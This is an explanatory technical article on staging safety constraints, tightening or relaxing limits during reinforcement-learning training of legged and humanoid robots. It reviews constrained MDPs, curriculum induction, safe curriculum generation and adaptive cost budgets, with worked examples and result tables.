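# Staged safety constraints in reinforcement learning for high-dimensional robots

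## Safety constraints in robot learning and what it means to stage them

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. A robot tries a movement, a scoring rule rates the result, and an algorithm adjusts the controller so that well-rated movements become more likely. Researchers have used it to make legged robots walk, squat and crawl. Safety constraints are limits the robot should respect as it learns, such as how far its body may tilt or how much torque a motor may deliver. Designers usually set these limits before training and keep them fixed. Staged constraints change during training, with some becoming stricter and others looser.

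Safety constraints are staged because protecting the robot conflicts with letting it learn. An untrained controller moves more or less at random, so it may find that standing still is the only acceptable behaviour under a strict limit. It can learn the task under a loose limit, but may do so in a way that would wreck a real robot.

### How a robot learns by trial and error

The usual mathematical description is the Markov decision process. At each time step the robot is in a *state* (its joint positions and velocities, say, and the orientation of its body). It takes an *action*, such as a set of motor commands, and receives a *reward*, a number that rates the outcome. The *policy* is the learned function that maps what the robot senses to what it does, and is typically a neural network. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over an episode:

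$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Here $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of a mobile robot docking at a station. The state is the robot's position error and velocity, the action is an acceleration, and the reward falls as speed, effort or distance from the dock increases.

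Much of this training happens in simulation, where many copies of a robot can run in parallel and a fall requires only a reset. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in this way. Their simulator computed the physics 200 times a second and the policy chose an action 50 times a second, so each ten-second episode contained 500 decisions. They randomly varied friction, pushes and sensor errors during training, then ran the finished policies on the real robot without further training.

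Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a common default for such work. It runs the current policy to collect a batch of episodes and estimates an advantage $\hat{A}$ for each action, meaning how much better the outcome was than the policy's average from that state. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. If $\varrho$ is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, PPO maximises the average of $\min(\varrho \hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\varrho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\hat{A})$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, once an action with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further does not increase the objective, which discourages large policy changes based on one batch. As Lee stresses, clipping restrains the update but does not bound what the robot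 does, so it does not guarantee safety. PPO also discards each batch after a few passes and collects another, which suits a simulator much better than a physical robot.

### What a limit can apply to

A bound on states restricts the conditions the robot may be in. For walking, Mestres and colleagues required the G1's base to stay at least 0.67 m above the ground, with sideways roll within 0.35 radians (about 20 degrees) and forward or backward pitch within 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees). The centre of pressure under the feet also had to stay inside the area that the foot contacts span. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) introduces simulated tasks with limits on joint angles, joint speeds, uprightness and foot force. A coefficient between 0 and 1 makes these limits harder or easier to satisfy.

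A bound on actions restricts what the policy may command, such as a torque or a target angle for a joint, and the designer can build it into the policy itself. In one construction that Lee describes, the network produces an unrestricted number $z$ and the command is $a = m + d\tanh z$, which always lies between $m-d$ and $m+d$. A bound on states can't be built in this way, because the state depends on physics as well as on the command. For example, the G1 has motors in its knees, but no motor directly sets how far its pelvis leans relative to the ground. The policy has to learn which commands keep the lean within bounds, unless the designer adds a safety filter, which changes an unsafe action before the robot executes it.

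Action bounds may not match the motors' real limits. Electric motors typically deliver less torque at higher speeds, so a policy trained in a simulator that allows peak torque at every speed can learn movements the real motors cannot make. On the G1, the policy outputs target angles and a low-level controller turns them into torques, so bounding the target angles limits torque only indirectly.

Designers can also limit a total. A *cost* is a number that counts violations, for example 1 for every time step on which the robot leans too far and 0 for every other step. The *cost budget* is the total that the designer allows. Putting the two together gives the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the standard formulation of the field:

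$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d$$

Here $c$ is the cost of one step and $d$ is the budget. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own budget. The *feasible policies* are those that stay within every budget.

### A limit on the total and a limit at every step

The expectation in the CMDP formula is an average over episodes, so policies with very different patterns of violations can satisfy the same constraint. In the 500-step episode above, suppose the budget is 5 violating steps and there is no discounting. One policy might lean too far for 5 steps, or a tenth of a second, in every episode. Another might commit no violations in 99 episodes out of 100, then fall at the start of the remaining one and stay on the floor for all 500 steps. Both average 5 violating steps per episode, so both are feasible, but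 their repair costs would probably differ.

The stricter alternative is a limit that must hold at every step. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as $\mathbb{P}[c(s_t,a_t) \le \xi] = 1$ for every $t$, where $\xi$ is the largest cost allowed at any step. The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls a problem with such limits a state-wise CMDP. *FISAR* (2020) shows that a per-step limit is equivalent to a total-cost limit with a binary cost, a finite episode, no discounting and a budget of zero.

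A limit on the probability that an episode contains any violation falls between the two. If that probability is capped at 5%, the policy that rarely collapses passes, but the policy that always leans for a tenth of a second fails. The probability of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of violating steps, so limiting the expected number to 0.05 per episode guarantees the 5% cap. That limit is far stricter than necessary because it also rules out the rarely collapsing policy, which averages 5 violating steps per episode.

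Mestres and colleagues wanted the per-episode guarantee but found that training directly on the yes-or-no outcome of an episode tended to stall. They suspect the signal was too sparse, because an untrained humanoid violates some constraint in nearly every episode and the outcome is nearly the same for a slightly better policy as for a slightly worse one. They instead used a per-step cost that rises smoothly as the robot nears the edge of the permitted states. Staging addresses the same difficulty by changing where that edge lies.

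Two families of algorithms for solving CMDPs recur in robot experiments:

- **Lagrangian methods** turn the budget into a penalty. They maximise $J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$, raising the multiplier $\lambda$ while the cost is over budget and lowering it when the cost is under.
- **Constrained policy optimization (CPO)**, which Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, keeps the budget as a constraint. At each update it looks for the best small change to the policy whose estimated cost still fits the budget.

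Neither family enforces a limit perfectly in practice. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) set the budget to zero in *GUARD*, a benchmark of simulated robots, and found that both families struggled to reach zero violations. Mestres and colleagues compared CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO with their own method, which follows the reward gradient as closely as it can while keeping the estimated cost under control. On a squatting task for the G1, with five seeds (independent training runs), their method was safer than both, earning more reward than CPO and about as much as the Lagrangian version. Ordinary PPO with a fixed penalty for violations did about as well, but only with a suitable penalty weight. That weight depended heavily on the task, and there was no clear way to choose it in advance.

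### Feasible states and the safe region

A robot can obey every limit now and still be certain to break one shortly. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with emergency braking. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second, so it needs 10 metres to stop. Eight metres from a wall, it has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the crash. *Feasible states* are the states from which some policy can still avoid a violation. A humanoid leaning 15 degrees and toppling fast may already be in an infeasible state, even though its tilt limit is 20 degrees.

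The states from which a robot can stay safe also depend on its policy. A robot with a poor policy will lose its balance in positions from which a better policy could recover. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines a policy's feasible region as the states from which that policy stays safe. This region always lies inside the full set of feasible states. Yang and colleagues compare a braking policy after 50 training steps with one after 10,000. The early policy drives into states where a violation is inevitable, while the later one avoids them. They argue that in a typical safe-learning algorithm, the region starts small and grows during training.

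The *safe region* is the set of states, chosen by the designer, in which the learning policy keeps control. It need not match the set of feasible states. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) defines it as every state within a distance $d$ of upright standing. When the robot leaves this region, a recovery policy, which is a separate controller, takes over and brings it back. If the distance measures posture alone, the safe region includes a nearly upright robot that may be moving too fast to recover, but excludes one in a deep, stable crouch.

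### Tightening and relaxing

A *curriculum* is a training plan that starts with easier cases and moves to harder ones as the policy becomes competent. For a legged robot, Lee suggests level ground and modest speeds first, then rough terrain and pushes. A staged constraint applies the same idea to safety limits.

*Tightening* means starting with loose limits and making them stricter. When Mestres and colleagues trained the G1 to crawl, they required its base and head to stay below a ceiling, which they lowered from 0.3 m to 0.2 m during training. The policy learned to crawl within the limit, while ordinary PPO with the same reward exceeded it. This comparison shows the effect of having a constraint, but isolating the effect of tightening it would require an ablation (an experiment that removes or fixes one component), in this case a run with the ceiling at 0.2 m from the start.

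*Relaxing* means starting with strict limits and loosening them. Daneshmand and colleagues increase the radius $d$ of the safe region over training, so the learning policy at first keeps control only close to upright standing and later over a wider range of postures.

Suppose the motor in a single robot joint has to raise a light arm, half a metre long with a 2 kg load at its end, from hanging straight down to horizontal, and hold it there. The torque from gravity is greatest when the arm is horizontal, where the motor must supply 2 × 9.81 × 0.5 = 9.81 newton-metres (N·m) to hold it still. The joint's gearbox breaks above 15 N·m.

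| Torque limit | Torque to spare at horizontal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 N·m | None (1.81 short) | Raised slowly, the arm stalls about 55 degrees from hanging; no policy can hold it at horizontal |
| 10 N·m | 0.19 | The task is possible but slow, and leaves almost no room for error |
| 15 N·m | 5.19 | The arm rises briskly and the gearbox survives |
| 30 N·m | 20.19 | Even crude policies can lift the load, and some will break the gearbox |

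With a torque limit of 8 N·m, no policy can complete the lift. At 10 N·m a solution exists, but the policy has to command at least 98% of the permitted torque through the last few degrees, and random exploration will seldom do that for long enough. At 30 N·m the policy learns the lift easily. In a simulator, a designer could start at 30 N·m and tighten the limit to 15, so that the policy learns the movement first and refines it afterwards. On a real arm, early attempts at 30 N·m could destroy the gearbox, so the sensible plan is to start at 10 and relax the limit towards 15.

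If the designer never allows more than 10 N·m, the arm is safe, but at the horizontal it accelerates at only about 1/27 of the rate the gearbox would permit. Performance lost because the limits exclude safe behaviour is called *conservatism*.

The direction of staging therefore tends to depend on how much harm a violation does during training. In simulation, a violation wastes some computing time, and only the final policy matters. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that real attempts take time, equipment, energy and often human effort for supervision and resets, and that a failure may damage something. Daneshmand and colleagues go further and argue that the number of falls, more than the final reward, decides whether training on a real robot is practical. The tendency does not always hold, since they ran their own experiments entirely in simulation but still counted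 falls as though each one mattered.

A policy that meets a limit will still meet it after the limit is relaxed, but the robot may then explore unfamiliar states. Each tightening step can make the current policy violate the new limit, and training then has to make the policy feasible again.

Mestres and colleagues prove a result about how fast that happens. For their method, with a fixed constraint and a constant step size, any initial excess cost shrinks with high probability by a constant factor per update, down to a floor set by estimation errors. If the factor were 0.99, about 37% of the excess would remain after 100 updates. They note that the proof does not directly cover the moving ceiling in the crawling task, although it still applies to updates made under the same constraint. Their experiments also break some of the proof's assumptions, including the required number of episodes per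 update. The result is a reason to leave time between changes to the ceiling, but it does not reliably predict how much time is needed.

### Schedules

The rule that moves a limit during training is its *schedule*. A clock-driven schedule depends only on how much training has taken place. A linear one has the form

$$d_k = d_{\text{start}} + (d_{\text{end}} - d_{\text{start}})\,\min(k/K,\ 1)$$

where $k$ counts policy updates and $K$ is the update at which the limit reaches its final value. If the crawling ceiling followed this rule with $K = 1{,}000$, it would drop by one centimetre every 100 updates, whether or not the robot had learned to crawl.

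A performance-driven schedule changes the limit only when the policy passes a test, or *gate*, such as succeeding in 80% of its last 100 episodes. This gives a slow learner more time before the limit changes, but the designer has to choose what to measure and what threshold to set. Training can get stuck permanently at an early stage if the threshold is too high, while one that is too low makes the schedule behave much like one based on training time alone.

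Lee warns against advancing a curriculum so quickly that the policy stops receiving useful learning signals, and recommends keeping some earlier cases in the training mix so that the policy does not forget them. Sudden changes in reward also cause problems for PPO because they change the targets for the second network it uses to predict future reward. Lee makes this point about rewards, but it should apply equally to costs, since constrained methods often predict future cost in the same way.

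### What "high-dimensional" means for a robot

The number of independently moving joints, or degrees of freedom (DoF), is a rough measure of a robot's dimension. Many results in safe reinforcement learning come from simulated robots with few joints. In the benchmark of Zhao and colleagues, the policy controls 2 joints on the Swimmer, 5 on the one-legged Hopper, 8 on the four-legged Ant and 10 on the two-legged Walker. The benchmark's Humanoid has only 6 controlled joints because its arms are fixed and it has no ankles. The tasks of Dulac-Arnold and colleagues range from a cart-pole with 1 action dimension to a quadruped with 12 and a humanoid with 21. The full version of the Unitree G1 has 29 DoF. For staged constraints on real robots, the relevant range is from about a dozen joints, typical of a four-legged robot, to about thirty.

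Safety constraints are harder to meet on high-dimensional robots partly because more joints mean more limits to satisfy at once. Suppose random exploration keeps each joint within its limits 99% of the time, independently of the others. All joints would then be within limits on 98% of steps for a 2-joint robot but only 75% for a 29-joint robot. Real joints are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the trend.

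Contact with the ground adds a different kind of difficulty, because the forces on the robot change abruptly whenever a foot sticks, slips, strikes the ground or leaves it. A four-legged robot has 16 possible combinations of feet on and off the ground, and the same joint command can steady the body in one combination and tip it over in another. A legged robot can correct its tilt and height only by pushing against the ground, so its feasible actions depend on which feet are in contact.

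Joint count alone is still a poor predictor of performance. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues found that their 12-action quadruped learned to walk faster than their 6-action walker, which they attributed to the quadruped's greater stability. Zhao and colleagues expected constrained methods to deteriorate steadily as robots gained joints, but saw no consistent trend across all the methods. On the more complex bodies, however, CPO and its relatives kept earning high reward but became less safe, while Lagrangian methods stayed safe but earned considerably less reward. Methods that correct each action through a separate safety layer did badly on the Ant. The largest body in that benchmark has 10 controlled joints, so all of this evidence comes from robots with fewer joints than the ones in question.

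## Staging shown on small problems: resets, task order and cost budgets

Some of the clearest evidence on staging comes from problems far smaller than controlling a legged robot, such as grids, a simulated lunar lander and a wheeled car. Training on these takes little compute, so researchers can train dozens of policies and compare a staged constraint with a fixed one. The G1's crawling experiment lacked that comparison. Of three methods tested this way, one changes the resets that protect the learner during training, one changes the task it practises, and one changes its cost budget.

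### Changing the rescue: curriculum induction

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) bases its method on how people teach a child to ride a bicycle. Training wheels prevent falls, but a child who kept them forever would never learn to ride properly, so an adult eventually takes them off and runs alongside instead. The method uses two learning algorithms. The *student* learns the task, and the *teacher* decides which safeguard is active at each stage.

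Each safeguard, or *intervention*, consists of a set of trigger states and a reset controller. When the student enters a trigger state, the reset controller takes over and moves it to a safe state. The states outside the trigger set therefore form the safe region. The student earns no reward for the rescued step, and the teacher limits how often it may need rescuing. If $U$ is the set of unsafe states, such as crashes, and $B_i$ is the set of trigger states for intervention $i$, the student's problem is

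$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{visits to } U] \le \kappa_i, \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{visits to } B_i] \le \tau_i$$

The limit $\tau_i$ discourages the student from relying on rescues, which will not be available after training.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that the finished policy is safe if the teacher is strict enough. Suppose the original task allows an average of $\kappa$ failures per episode, and the teacher allows $\kappa_i$ failures and $\tau_i$ rescues. If $\kappa_i + \tau_i \le \kappa$, every policy that is feasible with the intervention is also feasible without it. This holds even if every rescue prevented a crash. For example, if $\kappa = 0.1$ and rescues never fail, a policy that needs an average of 0.1 rescues per episode will crash in at most one episode in ten without them.

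They also prove that the student cannot fail during training if the trigger set contains every unsafe state and no single step leads from outside the trigger set to an unsafe state. The student then has to pass through a trigger state before it can crash, and the reset controller intervenes there. This works however badly the student behaves and in whatever order the teacher uses the interventions, so the teacher can choose the order purely to help the student learn.

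The guarantee assumes that the designer supplies the reset controllers in advance and that they succeed every time, from every trigger state. Turchetta and colleagues argue that some real systems come close to this, such as those that stop an aircraft from stalling. The teacher does not need to know how to perform the task, although the designer may need a rough idea of how the system moves near danger to choose the trigger states.

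The teacher's plan is a short sequence of interventions. Training moves from one to the next when the student's average return rises above one threshold and its rate of constraint violations falls below another. A plan with one switch has four parameters: two interventions and two thresholds. The teacher tries a plan on a new student, measures how well the finished student performs, and then picks another plan using Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess the thresholds, because the teacher sets them using earlier students' results.

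The first test was Frozen Lake, a 10 × 10 grid in which the student has to reach a goal without falling into a lake. The student can move in four directions but slips sideways on 20% of moves. Two of the three interventions are soft resets, which trigger one or two squares from a lake and move the student back one step. They allow an average of 0.1 rescues per episode. The third is a hard reset, which triggers one square from a lake, returns the student to the start and allows no rescues.

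The second test was Lunar Lander. The state has eight numbers, covering position, velocity, tilt, rotation and whether each leg is touching the ground. The four actions are to fire one of three engines or none. The terrain is rugged and changes every episode, and the lander cannot sense its height above the ground, so the only safe place to land is a flat pad in the middle. Both interventions put a funnel over the pad and rescue the lander if it leaves. One funnel is wide, and the other is so narrow that it is in effect a vertical column. On a map two units wide, a lander 0.1 units to the side of the pad has to stay above a height of 2 in the narrow funnel but only above 0.05 in the wide one.

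The table gives averages per student, from three independent repetitions of the whole procedure.

| Environment | Rescue during training | Success after training | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | None | 76.8% | 3,076 |
| Frozen Lake | Soft reset at one square, throughout | 85.0% | 0 |
| Frozen Lake | Soft reset at two squares, throughout | 82.7% | 0 |
| Frozen Lake | Hard reset throughout | 0% | 0 |
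| Frozen Lake | Learned sequence | 96.0% | 0 |
| Lunar Lander | None | 88.5% | 1,251 |
| Lunar Lander | Narrow funnel throughout | 72.7% | 0.9 |
| Lunar Lander | Wide funnel throughout | 79.2% | 3.5 |
| Lunar Lander | Learned sequence | 89.2% | 1.7 |

Nearly all of the safety came from the rescues, since every fixed intervention cut failures from thousands to almost none. Staging improved performance, raising success by 11 percentage points over the best fixed rescue on Frozen Lake and by 10 points on Lunar Lander. The fixed hard reset was extremely conservative, sending students back to the start so often that they never learned to reach the goal.

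A badly chosen sequence of interventions can work worse than keeping a single one throughout. Turchetta and colleagues also tried an earlier teaching algorithm that doesn't learn from previous students, so it has to experiment with the interventions on each new one. Its students succeeded 57% of the time on Frozen Lake, much less often than students that kept the same soft reset throughout.

The teacher learned to tighten the constraints on Frozen Lake and relax them on Lunar Lander. On Frozen Lake, it started with a soft reset and switched to the hard one, which reduced the number of rescues allowed to zero. The soft reset let students discover the goal but also let them undo mistakes that would be fatal after training. The hard reset made training more like the real task. On Lunar Lander, the teacher started with the narrow funnel and switched to the wide one, which enlarged the safe region.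 The narrow funnel made the pad easy to find but kept the student out of most of the sky.

In Lunar Lander, a few crashes still happened during training because the interventions did not fully meet the guarantee's conditions. The finished policies failed in about one landing in ten, whether or not they were trained with interventions. When Turchetta and colleagues reused the lander's plan on students with noisy sensors or a smaller neural network, failures during training again fell from more than a thousand to two or three. The success rate was about 2.5 percentage points lower than without interventions.

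Learning the plan takes a lot of training. For Lunar Lander, the teacher tried 14 plans on ten students each, and each student trained for 1.5 million steps, for a total of 210 million. At the G1's rate of 50 decisions a second, one student would need a little over 8 hours and the whole search about 49 days. Turchetta and colleagues suggest learning the plan in simulation and then using it on physical robots, but they did not test this. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) describes an alternative that adjusts a safety budget during a single training run and sets its parameters by rules of thumb instead of training a teacher. This method has no reset controllers, so the learner continues after a violation.

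A humanoid would need a different kind of rescue, because the lander's reset controller sets its speed and tilt to zero instantly, which is possible only in a simulator. A robot with 29 joints has at least 58 state variables, an angle and a velocity for each joint, and its action is 29 continuous commands, whereas the lander chooses one of four actions. Recognising danger may still be manageable, because a few quantities such as tilt and height reveal most falls. Recovery is harder, because the reset controller has to work from every combination of joint positions and speeds at which it might be triggered. Triggering it earlier makes recovery easier but shrinks the safe region. In a laboratory, a hoist could catch the robot, since the method lets the teacher use equipment that the student lacks. SafeExplorer relies on a recovery policy instead.

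### Changing the task: from low cost to high reward

A designer who has no reliable way to rescue the agent can start with tasks in which little can go wrong. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) divides curriculum learning into creating intermediate tasks, ordering them, and transferring knowledge from each to the next. *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice and ordering of tasks, putting safety first.

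In their experiments, each task consists of a goal's two coordinates and a tolerance, which is how close the robot must get to succeed. A nearby goal with a large tolerance is easy. The designer specifies the target tasks, and the algorithm selects the practice tasks that lead up to them.

Ordinary curriculum methods can make training more dangerous. In one test environment, a simple maze, the robot starts at the bottom left, the target goals lie along the top, and a hazardous area lies in between. CURROT, a method Pascal Klink and colleagues published in 2022, repeatedly moves the practice tasks as close to the targets as it can while the policy still earns enough reward. It does not account for cost, so it soon places goals inside the hazardous area. The robot then learns either to drive through the hazard or to stay away from the goals.

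The method of Koprulu and colleagues, safe curriculum generation (SCG), adds a condition on cost. If $q$ is the next collection of practice tasks, $q^*$ is the collection of target tasks and $q_+$ is a collection of recent successes, SCG solves

$$\min_q\ W(q, q^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_r(x) \ge \zeta \ \text{ and } \ V_c(x) \le \tilde d \ \text{ for every task } x \text{ in } q, \qquad W(q, q_+) \le \epsilon$$

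$V_r(x)$ and $V_c(x)$ are the current policy's expected reward and cost on task $x$. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far the tasks in one collection would have to move to match the other. The last condition keeps new tasks close to ones the policy has already managed.

Early in training there may be no tasks that satisfy both conditions, so SCG works towards them in three phases:

1. It looks for safe tasks. A task goes into a store of successes if its cost is no higher than the median cost in the store, and new tasks resemble the ones stored. This phase ends when the median cost falls to the threshold $\tilde d$.
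2. It looks for rewarding tasks in the same way, until the median reward reaches $\zeta$.
3. It moves towards the target tasks, keeping only those that meet both thresholds.

The weight on cost relative to reward can also change gradually within the first two phases, which makes the transition between them smoother.

A Lagrangian version of PPO trains the policy with the robot's safety limit fixed at a cost budget of zero. SCG changes only the tasks to which this budget applies. Training is staged in phases, and performance determines when it moves from one to the next.

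Koprulu and colleagues tested SCG in the maze and in simulations of a car that drives to a goal or pushes a box to one. They compared it with five existing curriculum methods, including CURROT, and with training on the target tasks from the start. They also built two simple safe versions of CURROT, one that subtracts cost from reward and one that uses only cost. All of these used the same Lagrangian PPO, with ten seeds in the maze and five for each car task. They measured safety during training by *constraint violation regret*, which adds up the expected cost above the budget over all training episodes. Episodes within the budget add nothing, so they cannot offset violations in other episodes.

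SCG reached zero cost on the target tasks and the highest median success rate in every environment. It also had the lowest violation regret of the methods that matched these results in each environment. In the maze, CURROT also ended with zero cost and 100% success but had many more violations during training. Some methods had as few violations as SCG or fewer but did not reliably learn the task. Training on the target tasks from the start produced the lowest regret in the maze, possibly because the robot became too cautious to reach the goals.

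In an ablation on the box-pushing task, removing either of the first two phases made little difference to violations during training, while removing both produced the most violations and the slowest learning. The safety phase mattered more for the finished policies. Without it, more than one of the five runs ended with a policy that still incurred costs on the target tasks. Making the gates stricter by halving $\tilde d$ from 1 to 0.5 sometimes reduced violations further, but results varied much more between runs and several finished policies were unsafe.

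*Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning* (Toonen and Simão, 2025) tested a simpler version of the idea, with up to seven hand-made navigation tasks in a fixed order and a constant cost limit of 5. A clock-driven schedule changed tasks after 10, 20, 40, 100, 300 and 700 epochs of 1,000 steps each. A performance-driven schedule moved on once the policy had completed enough epochs at a low expected cost. With Lagrangian PPO on the three hardest target tasks, the performance-driven schedule had the lowest regret, mainly because it reduced a spike in violations at the start of training. Its return was slightly lower than without a curriculum.

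With two of the four algorithms Toonen and Simão tried, however, many policies never passed all the gates and so never trained on the target task. Toonen and Simão noticed that policies often passed a gate at roughly the same time. They suggest using those times to design a better clock-driven schedule, which would guarantee that every policy reaches the target task.

The regret figures in both papers count violations on whatever task the policy is practising at the time, so a policy that spends longer on easy tasks will tend to have lower regret even if it would do badly on the target. In the maze, SCG's policies took the longest to become safe on the target tasks. That delay is harmless if the robot stays on its practice tasks until training ends, but it matters if someone wants to use the robot sooner. SCG also gives no guarantee about the total number of violations. If the initial tasks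 are unsafe, it may need several rounds of violations to find safe ones.

These problems are simpler than controlling a legged robot. The maze has a two-number state and a two-number action. The car has dozens of sensor readings, including distances to surrounding objects, but only two driven wheels. In all of these problems, a robot that does nothing is safe. A humanoid would fall over, so the first phase could search for a long time without finding a task of acceptable cost. The designer would have to add tasks that are safe for an untrained policy, such as moving while lying down or standing with support. The task description would also need to use quantities such as walking speed, slope and the strength of pushes instead of goal positions. It could still be short, because the number of parameters in a task does not have to grow with the number of joints.

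### Changing the budget: as strict as the policy can manage

Toonen and Simão left it to future work to change the cost budget during training. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) proposes a rule for doing so. Its constraint applies to the total cost of each episode instead of the average over episodes. An episode, or *rollout*, with return $R$ and total cost $C$ scores $R$ if $C$ is within the budget and zero otherwise. An untrained policy rarely scores under a strict budget, because it has to complete the task and stay within the budget in the same episode.

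The rule is to train with the budget closest to the target at which the current policy still scores well enough. Let $d^*$ be the target budget, $d_{\max}$ the loosest possible budget, and $V_t(d)$ the average score of the current policy when the budget is $d$. The training budget is

$$d_t = \arg\min_d\ (d - d^*)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_t(d) \ge \min\{\beta,\ V_t(d_{\max})\}$$

The threshold $\beta$ is 0.5 in all the main experiments. If a policy cannot score 0.5 even with the loosest budget, the minimum on the right means it only has to match the best score it can get. Loosening the budget never lowers a rollout's score, so a binary search can find the strictest acceptable budget.

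Suppose a robot has to cross a room. It scores 1 for succeeding, and each step in a puddle adds 1 to the cost. The target budget is 0 and the loosest is 16. The robot reached the far side in seven of its last ten rollouts, at costs of 2, 4, 6, 7, 9, 12 and 14. With $\beta = 0.5$, at least five of the ten rollouts have to succeed within the budget.

| Budget tried | Successes within budget | Average score | What the search does next |
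|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0.4 | Too strict, so it looks between 9 and 16 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.6 | Acceptable, so it looks for a stricter one down to 9 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 | Acceptable, so it tries 9 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.5 | Acceptable, and 8 was too strict, so the budget is 9 |

Training continues with a budget of 9, so the robot no longer receives a reward for crossings that cost 12 or 14. Suppose it improves and eight of its next ten rollouts succeed, at costs of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7. The fifth-lowest cost is 2, so the budget falls to 2. If the policy got worse, the same calculation would raise the budget again. A robot that succeeded only three times in ten, at costs of 4, 9 and 13, could not reach a success rate of 0.5 under any budget. The threshold would then drop to 0.3 and the budget would be 13, enough to reward all three successes.

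When there are no successes at all, Tzannetos and colleagues say their rule selects the loosest budget. Taken literally, though, the formula gives the target budget, because every budget scores zero and the target is the closest to itself. Anyone applying the method would need to program the loosest budget as an explicit exception, so that a first clumsy success earns a reward.

The calculation needs no extra rollouts, because the computer keeps the ten most recent rollouts for each task and rescores them under different budgets. Ten is a small sample, so the budget will fluctuate somewhat by luck. For example, if a policy's true success rate under some budget is 50%, there is about an 11% chance that ten rollouts will contain fewer than three or more than seven successes.

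Tzannetos and colleagues prove that staging helps in a deliberately simple case. The learner makes $H$ left-or-right choices, which lead to one of $2^H$ endpoints. Costs rise from left to right, and only the leftmost endpoint meets the target budget. A random policy reaches that endpoint with probability $1/2^H$. If the target budget applies from the start, the learner therefore needs about $2^H$ rollouts to get its first reward.

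With staging, the first budget accepts the left half of the endpoints. Half of all rollouts then earn a reward, and all the rewarded ones begin with a left turn, so the learner quickly learns the first choice. The next budget accepts only the left quarter, which teaches the second choice, and so on. By the theorem, the number of rollouts needed grows only as $H^3$. With a permitted failure probability of 5%, the formula gives about 2,750 rollouts for 12 choices, compared with 4,096 without staging. For 30 choices, it gives about 41,000, compared with more than a billion.

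The proof depends on costs rising steadily from left to right, so that the agent learns exactly one new choice from each new budget. Tzannetos and colleagues state that any tree can be rearranged to fit this pattern, but swapping left and right branches is not always enough. Suppose a tree with two choices has endpoints costing 0 and 3 on the left branch and 1 and 2 on the right. A budget of 1 accepts one endpoint on each side, so the agent learns nothing from it about the first choice. Staging could still help in such a tree, but the proof does not cover it. For a robot, the benefit of staging may similarly depend on whether movements that nearly meet a limit resemble those that do meet it. A robot that can walk under a high ceiling but has to crawl under a low one may gain little from learning to walk well first.

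The experiments used a tree with 12 choices and two navigation problems on a grid. In the navigation problems, the learner observes its position and heading and can move forward, turn left or turn right. Each step on a lava square has a cost of 1, and the target budget is zero. The harder version has 100 combinations of start and goal on opposite sides of the lava, and the learner also observes the goal's position. Tzannetos and colleagues trained each method ten times and compared the methods' average returns under the target budget.

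The adaptive budget outperformed every alternative, including the target budget from the start, no budget, and randomly chosen budgets. The most informative comparison is with a schedule that tightened the budget exponentially, based on elapsed training time. This schedule was tested at four lengths, and each worked well in some environments and poorly in others. The steadiest version tightened over half the training time and still did worse than the adaptive budget. Performance remained good for $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.9 in the tree, although higher values tightened the budget more slowly. Switching the learning algorithm to PPO gave similar results. A small language model trained under a gradually shrinking length limit solved 74% of simple maths problems within the final limit, compared with 61% when that limit applied from the start.

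These results measure performance under the final limit and leave out violations during training, which could be frequent while the budget is loose.

Unlike the grid, a legged robot would also have many limits at once. Binary search works because there is only one budget to adjust. With separate budgets for torque, joint angle and tilt, several combinations might be equally strict overall, and the rule does not specify which to use. One solution would be to scale all the limits together with a single coefficient, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues do.

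Rescoring old rollouts also works only for limits that affect the score but not the robot's movement. If the simulator cuts off any torque above 30 N·m, the designer cannot tell from a rollout recorded under that limit how the robot would have moved with a limit of 20 N·m. The designer would have to run the policy again at each limit in the search, or let the robot exceed the limit and record the excess as a cost.

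The target budget also has to suit the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports results for four methods on six simulated tasks, all with a budget of 20. On the Humanoid, all four methods ended with costs between 17 and 22 and rewards of roughly 5,500 to 6,250. On two navigation tasks, Push and Button, every method's reward fell to near zero. A budget that works for a robot with many joints can therefore be far too strict for a different task, and no schedule can fix a final budget that prevents the robot from doing its task.

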